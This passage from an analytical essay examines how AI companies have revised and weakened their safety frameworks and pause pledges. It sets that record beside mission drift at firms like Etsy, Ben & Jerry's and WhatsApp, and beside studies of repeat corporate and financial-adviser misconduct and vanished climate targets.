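The company published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. Across those eight, 64% of 392 material changes were silent on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one. About a third were silent only on the strict measure because, as with DeepMind's threshold, the company named the subject but didn't say what had changed. Zhu's rates exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions, and this makes the industry look a little better. Counting xAI's 88 changes as silent would raise the figures to 71% and 43%, by this reference's own calculation.

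On the strict measure, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference well within chance. Companies therefore left weakenings out entirely about as often as strengthenings, but when they did mention a subject, they were less likely to say that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger. The strict gap alone doesn't establish that companies hide bad news. It is also based on only 54 strengthenings, and some pairs of versions contributed as few as two.

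The most serious limitation is that Zhu was the only person who coded the data. He also wrote the coding rules, made the final decisions and had a hypothesis about the result. The independent checks all came from versions of Claude, a language model made by one of the companies in the study. Two Claude models agreed almost perfectly with his codes on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was only about 0.60 on whether the company had announced the change, which is below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions.

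When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of weakenings fell only from 77% to 75% and the strict rate of silence from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The claim that most changes to existing commitments weaken them is therefore reasonably solid, but the 30% could easily change again if human coders repeated the work.

The 75% figure also lacks a comparison with other industries. Banks or drug companies may revise their voluntary policies in much the same way, in which case the figure would reflect a general corporate pattern and be little evidence about AI labs in particular.

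### Does one revision predict the next?

Zhu's counts allow a rough test of whether a company that mostly weakened its framework in one revision did so again in the next, a question he does not address. The shares below and the calculations that follow are this reference's own. Each share is the number of weakened commitments (including removed and relocated ones) divided by the number weakened or strengthened. The table covers the three labs with more than one traced revision and leaves out a ten-day edit by xAI that made a single material change.

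| Lab | Revision | Weakenings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 of 57 | 82% |
| Anthropic | 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 of 60 | 93% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 of 16 | 38% |
| xAI | February to August 2025 | 17 of 27 | 63% |
| xAI | August to December 2025 | 1 of 4 | 25% |
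| xAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 of 34 | 71% |

This gives four pairs of earlier and later revisions, one each for Anthropic and DeepMind and two for xAI. Only Anthropic followed a mostly weakening revision with another. DeepMind went from mostly weakening to mostly strengthening, and xAI changed direction twice. There is almost no correlation (about 0.01) between the earlier share and the later one.

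The correlation of 0.01 comes from only four steps, which are far too few to show that a lab's last revision doesn't predict its next one. The usual 95% interval runs from −0.96 to 0.96, so the data are compatible with both near-perfect persistence and near-perfect reversal. Zhu separately traced Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found four weakenings and no strengthenings. Adding that step alone raises the correlation to 0.34.

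The steps are also hard to compare. Two other versions of Anthropic's policy came out between the two revisions in the table, and xAI's 25% is based on four changes. A company also has more room to weaken an ambitious framework than one it has just weakened, so DeepMind's better second result may mean only that it had already made the cuts it wanted. Several of the revisions date from 2026, when new legal duties were pushing all the labs to rewrite their frameworks at once.

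Tracing more revisions would help, but even tracing every numbered revision in Zhu's collection would produce only 12 steps, seven of them Anthropic's. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 would require about 29 steps.

For now, the pooled figure of roughly three weakenings of existing promises for every strengthening is a better starting point for forecasting a framework's next revision than the lab's own last revision. Weakenings outnumbered strengthenings in nine of the twelve pairs, and removing any one company from the data leaves the overall share of weakenings between 67% and 78%. A forecaster can then adjust for what they know about the company's circumstances.

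### Promises too vague to break

Auditors can count breaches only if the promises are clear enough to breach. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used only the text of the frameworks and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". The median score was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because the standard was demanding, since those industries had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so companies could have made much stronger promises.

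None of the twelve frameworks scored above 50% for committing the company to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI got 50%, and the other eight got 25% or less. xAI got its 50% for a statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". It would be very difficult to catch a company breaking that promise. Most of the frameworks also leave the final decision to the company's own leaders.

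A company can also make its record harder to judge by changing the wording of its commitments. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, and the final framework that xAI published weeks later did not contain them. This was probably not a breach, because the draft covered only future models, and xAI may also have had other reasons to drop the thresholds. But a count of breaches would miss that the thresholds were removed at about the time they would have started to matter.

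The scores rate written policies, and the researchers could not tell whether a company does more or less than it writes down. They work at SaferAI, and disclose that this non-profit helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They put Meta slightly ahead of DeepMind, while two broader scorecards put DeepMind well ahead because those scorecards also count things like published safety research. Anthropic's leading score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

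### The weakened pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a wider scope than the other audits. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+ and xAI got an F.

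The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The other audits broadly support the finding, but the changes differ. Anthropic gave up the unilateral pause, and OpenAI added a clause about rivals' releases. Google DeepMind's third framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, lets it consider how little risk a model adds to what competitors are already doing. Meta's case supports the finding least. Zhu reports that Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and listed the change in its changelog. He coded the change as going in both directions because the old text already told the company to reduce the risk to moderate, and the new text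 allows release only after that has happened.

Four labs weakened this pledge within about eighteen months, which suggests shared pressure, as with the limits on military use. The finding therefore can't help anyone choose between them. All four had done fairly well on the White House commitments in 2024, with scores from 67% to 83%, so a good score did not guarantee that a lab would keep this pledge. Testing whether the scores help predict conduct at all would require comparable labs that kept their pledges intact.

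The grades are a poor measure of whether a company keeps its promises. Anthropic got a C+ in the December 2025 winter edition and again in the summer, although it dropped its pause commitment in between. The graders were judging how good each company's practices were, and a company can abandon a promise and still do more than its competitors.

The institute's judgement warrants caution for several reasons. The institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risks, and several of the experts share its concerns, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not answer its survey. Mistral, a French developer that finished last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because those companies' customers build in their own safety controls.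 The index's section on safety frameworks also uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so its agreement with Stelling and colleagues is not independent confirmation.

The cut-off date also matters because it falls before OpenAI's delay of Astra and Anthropic's November pause in releases. Both companies held back even though they had already weakened their pledges. Still, when a lab drops a pledge, outsiders can no longer point to a rule if the lab decides not to hold back.

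### What the law requires when a framework changes

Two sets of rules now cover these rewrites. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Zhu, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must review their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must provide a changelog with each update, explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

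Neither requires a company to list every commitment that it changed. A company has to explain its changes, but a sentence about clarifying definitions might well be enough, and California's law does not define a material modification. Zhu proposes that companies be required to list each material change and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, would provide most of this information automatically. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its policy, though not for version 3.0, the largest. For the small revision that followed, the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries left out one and did not say whether another strengthened or weakened the commitment.

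So far there is no sign that the duties have made revisions easier to follow. On the strict measure, 60% of material changes were silent in the three accounted-for revisions before California's law took effect, and 67% were silent in the five after it. There are too few revisions to attribute the increase to the law, and those before and after came mostly from different companies.

Some changes are easy to miss even for people who look for them. By late March 2025, before either set of rules applied, Meta had replaced its framework with an edited file under the same version number. The framework had covered models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones, but the edited version covered only models that would exceed them. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, with a changelog for each version. But Zhu found that the three earlier versions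 were no longer on the site that hosts it, so outsiders have no way to check the changelog against them.

The law may also change which kinds of departure people see. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but a developer that rewrites the framework first only has to publish and justify the new text. This gives a lab that expects to miss a commitment a good reason to revise it in advance, and a lab writing a new framework a good reason to keep it vague. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, but they regard that exposure as the whole point of making them. If labs respond to these incentives, the next few years should bring fewer breaches and more announced revisions, and anyone who judges labs by counting breaches will conclude that they have become more reliable, whether or not they have.

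## Mission-driven companies outside AI

Zhu counted how often AI developers weaken their promises, but nobody has done the same for shops, banks or drug companies. The available evidence is a handful of well-documented companies that promised to put a purpose ahead of profit, some statistics on companies owned by non-profit foundations, and a few large studies of lenders to the poor. The record looks much worse in the famous cases than in the statistics.

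### Etsy

Etsy, an online market for handmade goods, opened in 2005. In May 2012 it became a certified B Corporation, a status that the non-profit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Etsy (2012) announced that it would be among the biggest of more than 500 certified companies.

As a condition of the certificate, B Lab required Delaware companies such as Etsy to become benefit corporations within a few years, which is much the same legal form that Anthropic later chose. Posner (2015) quotes B Lab's reason, that a mission would then "better survive new management, new investors, or even new ownership".

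Etsy took on new investors when it listed its shares in April 2015 at $16 each. Its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, wrote that he rejected the idea that a company had to choose between being public and being responsible. He quoted that statement a year later, when B Lab renewed Etsy's certificate, according to EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gets Recertified as B Corp*. By May 2017 the shares were trading at about $11, and a hedge fund that owned roughly 2% of them called on Etsy to explore a sale, complaining of slower growth and higher costs (Fortune's *Etsy Might Sell Itself If a Hedge Fund Has Its Way*, 2017). Etsy replaced Dickerson with Josh Silverman the same day. It cut 22% of its workforce that year, or about 230 people, according to King's *Etsy Is Reorganizing Its Workforce, Which Includes More Layoffs* (2017).

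In November Silverman gave up Etsy's B Corp certification. In his statement, which EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure* printed in full, he called conversion "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies". That was fair at the time, since no listed company converted until the software firm Veeva did in 2021. Silverman also wrote that Etsy had been saying for the past year that it would not convert, so the decision may predate his appointment.

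Not all of this can be blamed on the stock market, because Etsy's first departure came 18 months before its listing. In October 2013, under Dickerson, Etsy began letting sellers use outside manufacturers, which many sellers saw as a betrayal of the handmade idea. Its conduct after 2017 was also mixed. It nearly doubled its commission on sales between 2018 and 2022, but in 2019 it started paying to offset the carbon emissions from its deliveries.

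### Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's tried a stronger safeguard. When Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the ice cream company in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board with authority over its social mission and brand integrity. According to a lawsuit the company later filed, quoted in Fortune (2022), the founders had insisted that the agreement spell this out.

A dispute over the agreement first reached a court after twenty-two years. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories. Several American states sold or restricted their holdings in Unilever as a result. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee who would keep selling in the territories, and Ben & Jerry's sued its parent company. The two sides settled in late 2022. Fortune (2024) reports that Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and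 humanitarian groups chosen by the independent chair.

Less than two years later, in November 2024, Ben & Jerry's sued again, alleging among other things that Unilever had blocked donations to two of those groups. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner imposed retroactive nine-year term limits, which removed three directors, including the chair. By late January 2026 six of the eight board members had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever. Ben & Jerry's also alleges that Magnum changed the bylaws so that the board could meet without any independent directors (ConfectioneryNews, *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle*, 2026). The company's charitable foundation joined the lawsuit after its funding stopped, according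 to McQuiston's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* (2026).

Unilever maintains that the contracts allowed everything it did (BakeryandSnacks, *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase*, 2026). Magnum says it wants to strengthen a "values-driven, non-partisan" brand (RTTNews, *Ben & Jerry's Dispute Escalates As Three Independent Board Members Are Removed*). On 21 August 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit and part of an eighth (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). Cohen is now campaigning for Magnum to sell Ben & Jerry's (Fortune, *They ain't got no soul*, 2026).

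It is still unclear whether either owner committed a breach. There was certainly a departure, because by January 2026 the independent board had no independent members. I think the history shows that the first two decades were a poor predictor of what came later.

 

For most of that time, the board's activism cost Unilever little and probably helped sell ice cream. The agreement worked poorly when the activism first became very expensive.

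### WhatsApp

WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, had the motto "No ads! No games! No gimmicks!", according to Marketing Brew's *Ads are coming to WhatsApp* (2025). In 2012 they publicly defended charging users a small subscription fee instead of showing ads. Facebook, now Meta, bought the company in 2014 for $22 billion, and Koum assured users that the sale would not compromise their privacy.

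Meta later dropped the fee, according to GB News' *WhatsApp confirms ADVERTS are coming to world's most popular chat app*. The fee had been the founders' alternative to advertising. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. During the 2014 merger review, Facebook had told the European Commission that it could not reliably match WhatsApp and Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission found that such matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It judged the conduct at least negligent and fined the company €110 million, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017). Facebook acknowledged the infringement. The merger approval stood because the Commission had also assessed the deal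 on the assumption that matching was possible.

The fine was roughly half a per cent of the purchase price. Facebook received it for giving a regulator false information about what it could already do, which is worse than breaking a promise.

Acton left in 2017 and Koum in 2018 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), but Meta did not announce advertising in WhatsApp until June 2025, years later than observers would have expected when the two left. Meta reportedly planned to put advertisements in WhatsApp's Status feature, but dropped the plan in 2020 and disbanded the team (The Irish Times' *Are WhatsApp adverts the tip of an iceberg?* (2025)). As late as 2023, it denied considering them. The advertisements announced in 2025 were limited to the Updates tab, away from private chats. They can draw on data from connected Facebook and Instagram accounts, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp introduces ads using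 Instagram and Facebook data* (2025).

WhatsApp's history is also part of Meta's own record as an AI lab, because Mark Zuckerberg ran the company throughout. From 2016, observers could have predicted that WhatsApp would move away from its pledge, but not when, so their forecast would have been little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on the pledge for the next five years.

### Two charities that became companies

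Compartamos began in Mexico in 1990 as a charity that made small loans to poor people, mostly women. It was first funded by donors, including CGAP, a microfinance research centre at the World Bank. To raise commercial money for faster growth, the charity and other investors set up a for-profit finance company, which later became a bank. In April 2007 the owners sold 30% of the bank's shares on the stock market, and investors sought 13 times as many shares as were on offer (CGAP 2007).

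The sale raised $458 million. Private Mexican investors, including the bank's top executives, collected $150 million of it, according to MicroCapital. Borrowers at the time were paying about 90% a year in interest and tax. The Center for Global Development compared the effect on microfinance to a "Richter-9 earthquake". But most of the gains did not go to private individuals. Before the sale, the original charity, the non-profit ACCION's investment fund and the World Bank's private-sector arm together held 68% of the shares, according to *What Would Leland Stanford Do?* (2007).

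Whether Compartamos abandoned its mission depends on how one defines that mission. It had 616,000 borrowers by the end of 2006, far more than donations would probably have funded. But if it promised to put poor borrowers' benefit ahead of investors', a 90% interest rate alongside exceptional profits is hard to defend. The managers cut interest rates after public criticism, so the criticism had some effect even though the company had already sold its shares.

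Blue Cross of California, a non-profit health insurer, moved much of its business into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint. It sold part of WellPoint to the public in 1993, raising $517 million (*WellPoint Health Networks Inc*). When the group sought to become fully for-profit, it needed approval from Gary Mendoza, the state's Commissioner of Corporations, and offered $100 million in charitable donations. According to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, Mendoza refused because he thought the amount bore no relation to the value the insurer had built up as a charity.

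Regulators required Blue Cross to dedicate its whole 80% stake in WellPoint to charity (Los Angeles Times, *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan*, 1996). Two new health foundations eventually received more than $3.2 billion in cash and shares, 32 times the first offer (Community Catalyst, *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets*, 2004). Blue Cross plans converted in more than a dozen states, but Maryland and Kansas rejected conversion proposals outright (Gray, *In This Issue*, 2003).

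Mendoza saved the charity's money but did not keep the insurer non-profit. WellPoint then behaved like any large company. When it later agreed to merge with a competitor, its executives stood to receive between $147 million and $356 million, according to KFF Health News' *WellPoint Health Networks Executives To Receive at Least $147M in Payments*. In OpenAI's restructuring, by contrast, the non-profit kept formal control as well as shares.

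### After the first departure

In all five cases, one step away from the original arrangement led to another.

| Company | First step | Later step | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etsy | Lets sellers use outside manufacturers, 2013 | Gives up its certificate, 2017 | Stock-market listing, new chief executive |
| Ben & Jerry's | Unilever overrides the boycott, 2022 | Magnum's term limits help empty the independent board, by 2026 | Settlement, second lawsuit, new owner |
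| WhatsApp | Announces links to Facebook identities, 2016 | Introduces advertising, 2025 | Both founders leave |
| Compartamos | Charity sets up a for-profit company | Sells shares to the public, 2007 | Rapid growth |
| Blue Cross of California | Sells part of WellPoint, 1993 | Becomes for-profit, 1996 | Regulator demands the full value for charity |

Five out of five is worth very little as a frequency, since these companies are famous for how their stories ended.

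The third and fourth columns are more informative than the count. At Etsy, WhatsApp and Ben & Jerry's, the people who made the promise were not the ones who took the later step. Those cases mostly show that promises do little to bind successors and buyers. They are more relevant to DeepMind under Google than to OpenAI or Anthropic, where founders have rewritten their own commitments. Compartamos and Blue Cross are more like OpenAI, because largely the same managers ran the charity and the company that grew out of it.

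### Companies that foundations own

Some structures have lasted much longer, such as the industrial foundation, a non-profit that owns a business and usually treats preserving it as its main purpose. These foundations are common in northern Europe, and *What Do We Know (and Not Know) about Industrial Foundations?* (Thomsen, 2012) lists Bosch, Tata and Maersk among the companies they own.

In 1889 the physicist Ernst Abbe set up a foundation for Carl Zeiss, the German optics company, and it still owns the company today. Abbe's charter gave workers unusual rights for the time, including paid holidays and pensions. The foundation's ownership outlasted two world wars and the division of Germany, although East Germany nationalised the original factories. But Zeiss used forced labour and made military optics under the Nazis, so having a permanent owner with an admirable charter did not guarantee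 that the company would behave well.

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and weight-loss drugs, is publicly traded, but a foundation holds most of the votes through a special class of shares. In October 2025, the foundation forced out the chair and most of the other directors after the company had lost ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly. The foundation had real control and used it to make the company compete harder.

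The best statistics come from Denmark, where *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned firms with tens of thousands of others between 2003 and 2012. It estimated that a foundation-owned firm had a 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, against 10% for other firms. Part of this gap arises because founders typically hand a company over to a foundation when it is around 30 years old, so firms that fail young are never counted as foundation-owned. But even among firms that survived to age 30, about 80% of the ordinary ones had disappeared by age 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

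Foundation-owned firms were not significantly less likely than family firms to close or be taken over, so a committed owner of either kind may be what matters. The researchers also accept that founders probably choose foundation ownership for companies that already suit it. Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the work. The original article omitted this funding, which Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) later disclosed in *Corrigendum*. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' independence.

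The larger problem is that a company's survival doesn't show it kept its promises, since it can last a century and drop every social commitment it started with. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* is more relevant. It describes a study across 28 countries in which foundation-owned firms scored about eight percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. Such ratings rely heavily on companies' own disclosures, a weakness they share with the audits of AI labs.

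### Hundreds of lenders instead of one

Mission drift is when an organisation's priorities gradually move away from its stated purpose. Microfinance is the only field where researchers have tested for it across hundreds of organisations. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in microfinance, warned that better-off clients tend to crowd out poorer ones. If he was right, the average loan should grow as lenders age, because richer people borrow more.

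*Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) examined data on 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008 and found no general drift. The average loan, adjusted for local prices, was slightly smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although average incomes in developing countries had roughly doubled. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Lending to groups and in rural areas, two other signs of reaching the poor, had increased. Only the lenders' stated preference for women had weakened.

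Mersland and Strøm also tested what drives loan size. Lenders that earned more profit per client made larger loans, as Yunus feared, but so did lenders with higher costs per client, and costs mattered more. A rise of one standard deviation in cost went with a rise of about 0.85 standard deviations in loan size, compared with 0.54 for profit. They attribute the lack of drift to lenders becoming more efficient as they grew, which made small loans affordable and offset the effect of profit on loan size.

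There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The lenders had all submitted to ratings, mainly to attract funding, and the data usually cover only four years for each lender. Loan size also does not measure price, so Compartamos could charge 90% interest on tiny loans and still pass the test easily. And Mersland and Strøm did not separately test lenders that had changed from non-profit to for-profit, which is the comparison most relevant to OpenAI. They do cite earlier work by Fernando, which found that 39 lenders that had become regulated financial institutions had not lost sight of their mission.

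*Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009), which used 2007 data on 600 lenders in 84 countries, did find signs of drift among lenders that were commercialising rapidly. They made larger loans and served wealthier clients. The two findings are compatible, since an industry can hold steady on average while its fastest-commercialising members move away from the poor. Anyone who has read only about Compartamos will overestimate how often organisations abandon their missions. But the leading AI labs resemble the rapid commercialisers much more than the average lender, so the industry average is probably the wrong base rate for them.

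### What carries over to AI labs

The need for outside capital limits which companies can use foundation ownership. Thomsen and colleagues think it suits companies whose own cash flow can pay for much of their growth, and foundation-owned companies tend to grow more slowly than listed ones. OpenAI's founders gave up the pure non-profit form because they needed billions from outside. Novo Nordisk partly solves this problem with two classes of shares. Anthropic's listing plans are similar, except that its founders hold many of the votes themselves. But the need for capital can't fully explain the labs' departures from their commitments, because Google and Meta both dropped limits on military use even though they could pay for AI out of their existing profits.

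The lenders in Mersland and Strøm's data kept to their mission while adding clients at 44% a year, so rapid growth does not by itself push an organisation off its mission. Their mission was protected because it got cheaper to carry out as they grew. Some AI safety commitments may work the same way. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, for instance, could well become cheaper to run with practice. Protecting models against state-backed thieves seems more likely to get harder as the models become more valuable, and a lab that pauses to do it may lose its place to a competitor. A small lender that kept serving villages faced no equivalent penalty. This gives a rough way to sort commitments in advance, by whether they will become easier or harder to keep, without judging anyone's character.

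The biggest difference is in the stakes. Etsy's sellers could move to another site, and a WhatsApp user who dislikes advertisements can avoid the Updates tab, but people harmed by a dangerous AI model may never have dealt with the company that made it. A chance of departure that would be tolerable in a handicrafts market could be far too high for a safeguard against biological weapons. Late remedies are also less useful. The European Commission fined Facebook almost three years after the misleading statements, when the merger was long complete. By contrast, Mendoza could get $3.2 billion from Blue Cross because the company needed his approval before it converted.

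## Studies of whether past conduct predicts later conduct

Famous cases like Etsy and WhatsApp can't show how often one departure follows another. Researchers have used much larger samples to study repeat conduct in other fields, but not yet to study AI labs' promises. The ideal test compares people or companies that have a record with others in the same position that have none. Few studies of companies manage this, and the obstacles they face would also distort a ranking of AI labs.

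### Companies that break the law again

The sociologist Edwin Sutherland collected court and government agency decisions against the seventy largest US industrial and mercantile corporations. In *White Collar Crime* (1949), he likened the companies to professional thieves and wrote that "a large proportion of the offenders are recidivists", or repeat offenders. Sutherland (1945) had earlier counted 547 decisions, nearly eight per company, but only 49 came from criminal courts. The Heritage Foundation's *The Sociological Origins of "White-Collar Crime"* objects that he equated regulators' adverse decisions with criminal convictions.

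A bigger problem for forecasting is that a high rate of repetition doesn't show that one offence predicts the next. If the seventy companies had been equally law-abiding and the 547 decisions had fallen on them at random, more than 99% of the companies would still have had at least two decisions against them. Over enough years almost every large company becomes a repeat offender, so the label does little to separate the worst companies from the rest.

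A company's size can also be mistaken for a tendency to break rules. If every factory has a 2% chance of a violation each year, a company with a hundred factories will have at least one violation in about 87% of years, compared with 2% for a company with one factory.

A company's industry matters too. *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality*, which used data on 80 American industrial organisations, links low profitability across an industry to more frequent serious violations of environmental law. If an industry stays unprofitable for a decade, its members may offend repeatedly without any of them being unusually dishonest. (Neither profitability nor company size was associated with minor violations.)

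Enforcement records can overstate or understate how often offenders repeat. Inspectors who return to places where they found problems before tend to find more there, which exaggerates repetition. Missed offenses have the opposite effect. Most scholars think authorities detect fewer than 30% of modern cartels, which are secret agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up markets. If each cartel has a 30% chance of being detected, independently of the others, a company that joins two has only a 9% chance of having both on its record.

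Later researchers tried to separate these influences with event history analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event changes over time and with earlier events. Baucus and Near (1991) reported that companies were more likely to commit a violation if they had committed others before, were large, or belonged to certain industries. In *Deterring Corporate Crime*, Simpson and Koper (1992) followed 38 corporations that had faced at least one serious antitrust charge between 1928 and 1981. They found some evidence, which they described as not robust, that past guilty verdicts and the reclassification of antitrust offences from misdemeanours to felonies made companies less likely to reoffend.

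Every company in Simpson and Koper's sample had already faced a charge, so they could not compare offenders with companies that had clean records. Their result is still a useful caution, because it suggests that a past offence can predict either more or less offending later. The offence may reflect a lasting tendency, or it may have led to a punishment that deterred the company from offending again.

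Enforcement records alone make it hard to tell whether a company has reformed. In *Crime and Punishment*, Shirley (2023) studied companies that settled criminal cases through deferred or non-prosecution agreements. Under these agreements, a company avoids a conviction, and prosecutors can require it to make changes. The authorities later punished these companies for less misconduct, but Shirley also found evidence against reform as the explanation.

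### Financial advisers with a record

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, came much closer to the ideal test. They used the public records of all 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They counted six of the 23 kinds of event in those records as misconduct, including criminal convictions, regulatory sanctions and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award.

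About 0.6% of advisers had a new misconduct disclosure in a given year. Among currently registered advisers with any misconduct on their record, 27% had two or more disclosures, compared with the roughly 2% expected if misconduct occurred at random. The paper's abstract gives the share of repeat offenders as roughly a third, rather than 27%.

Malpractice cases are less concentrated among American doctors than misconduct is among financial advisers. The cases occur at a similar yearly rate, roughly 1%, but eventually affect more than half of all doctors. Egan and colleagues take this to mean that malpractice is largely random, so a single case is much weaker evidence about a doctor than a single disclosure is about an adviser.

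The researchers compared advisers with colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Those with a record were 2.4 percentage points more likely to have a new disclosure, which made them about five times as likely as the average adviser to have one. Company size, industry and local regulation can't explain that gap, because the colleagues shared all three. Closer scrutiny might explain some of it, since a supervisor or customer who knows about an adviser's past may be quicker to complain.

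The effect faded slowly. An adviser had an 11% chance of another disclosure one year after the first, roughly 4% after five years, and 1.5% after nine years, which was still more than double the average. A single scandal can produce several disclosures over a year or two, which may inflate the early figures but can hardly explain the above-average rate nine years later.

A recent disclosure multiplied an adviser's risk of a new one the following year by about 18, so customers have good reason to check an adviser's record. But 89% of advisers with a recent disclosure had no new one the following year, so a prediction that a particular offender would reoffend within a year would usually have been wrong. The multiplier also can't carry over to AI labs. It can be that large only because misconduct is rare among advisers. If half of all labs would drop a certain kind of promise under pressure,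 a bad record could at most double the risk.

Egan and colleagues also found that misconduct persisted within firms. A firm whose share of advisers with new misconduct was one percentage point higher in one year tended to have a share a third of a point higher in the next. Firms where an owner or executive had a record of misconduct had misconduct rates about 37% above the average.

Hiring helps explain this. Nearly half of advisers left their firm in the year after misconduct, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who left found another job in the industry within a year. Their new firms often already employed more people with misconduct records and were less likely to dismiss anyone for new misconduct. So a firm's record persists partly because the firm keeps attracting people with such records. This is a reason to watch who joins and leaves an AI lab after it departs from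 a commitment, as well as what the lab announces.

### Pledges that companies write themselves

Climate pledges resemble the labs' commitments more closely than the rules against advisers cheating clients do. Companies choose and word their own pledges and report on their own progress, while advisers are bound by rules that somebody else wrote.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracked 1,041 companies that had targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The data came from the companies' answers to the main international survey on corporate emissions. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or its emissions from purchased energy.

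| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 61% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it before the final results were due | 320 | 31% |

In 2017 the Finnish airline Finnair announced that by 2020 it would cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17% from 2013 levels. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), Finnair's 2020 financial statements did not mention that target, but the company had two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

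Some vanished targets covered a company's total emissions, so Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from the company's disclosed emissions data. They found that 63% of these companies would have missed their targets. If the same was true of the other vanished targets, about 28% of all the companies missed their targets, over three times the share that reported doing so. But 37% of the companies that Jiang and colleagues could check would have met their targets, so silence about a target does not prove failure. Some companies had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones.

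Companies with more ambitious targets were no more likely to report failure. Slow progress was a better warning sign, since companies whose targets later disappeared had been more likely to fall behind schedule in earlier years. The equivalent for AI labs would be to check whether a lab is on schedule to have its promised safeguards ready, which could be a better guide to whether it will keep that promise than what happened to an older one.

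Targets vanished more often in countries that required companies to disclose environmental information (34%) than in those that did not (22%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that dropping a target may harm a company less than missing it when more people are watching. They also allow that companies in the other countries may report their successes less accurately. The first explanation, if right, supports the earlier concern that California's law will encourage AI developers to rewrite a commitment before they break it.

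The 61% figure may be too high for companies in general, because companies reported their own results and those with 2020 targets were more valuable and had better environmental records than others in the survey. The pandemic also cut many companies' emissions in the target year. Most importantly, the study did not test whether companies that missed or dropped a 2020 target did the same with their next one, so it provides a base rate for one kind of voluntary promise but no evidence on whether breaking one predicts breaking another.

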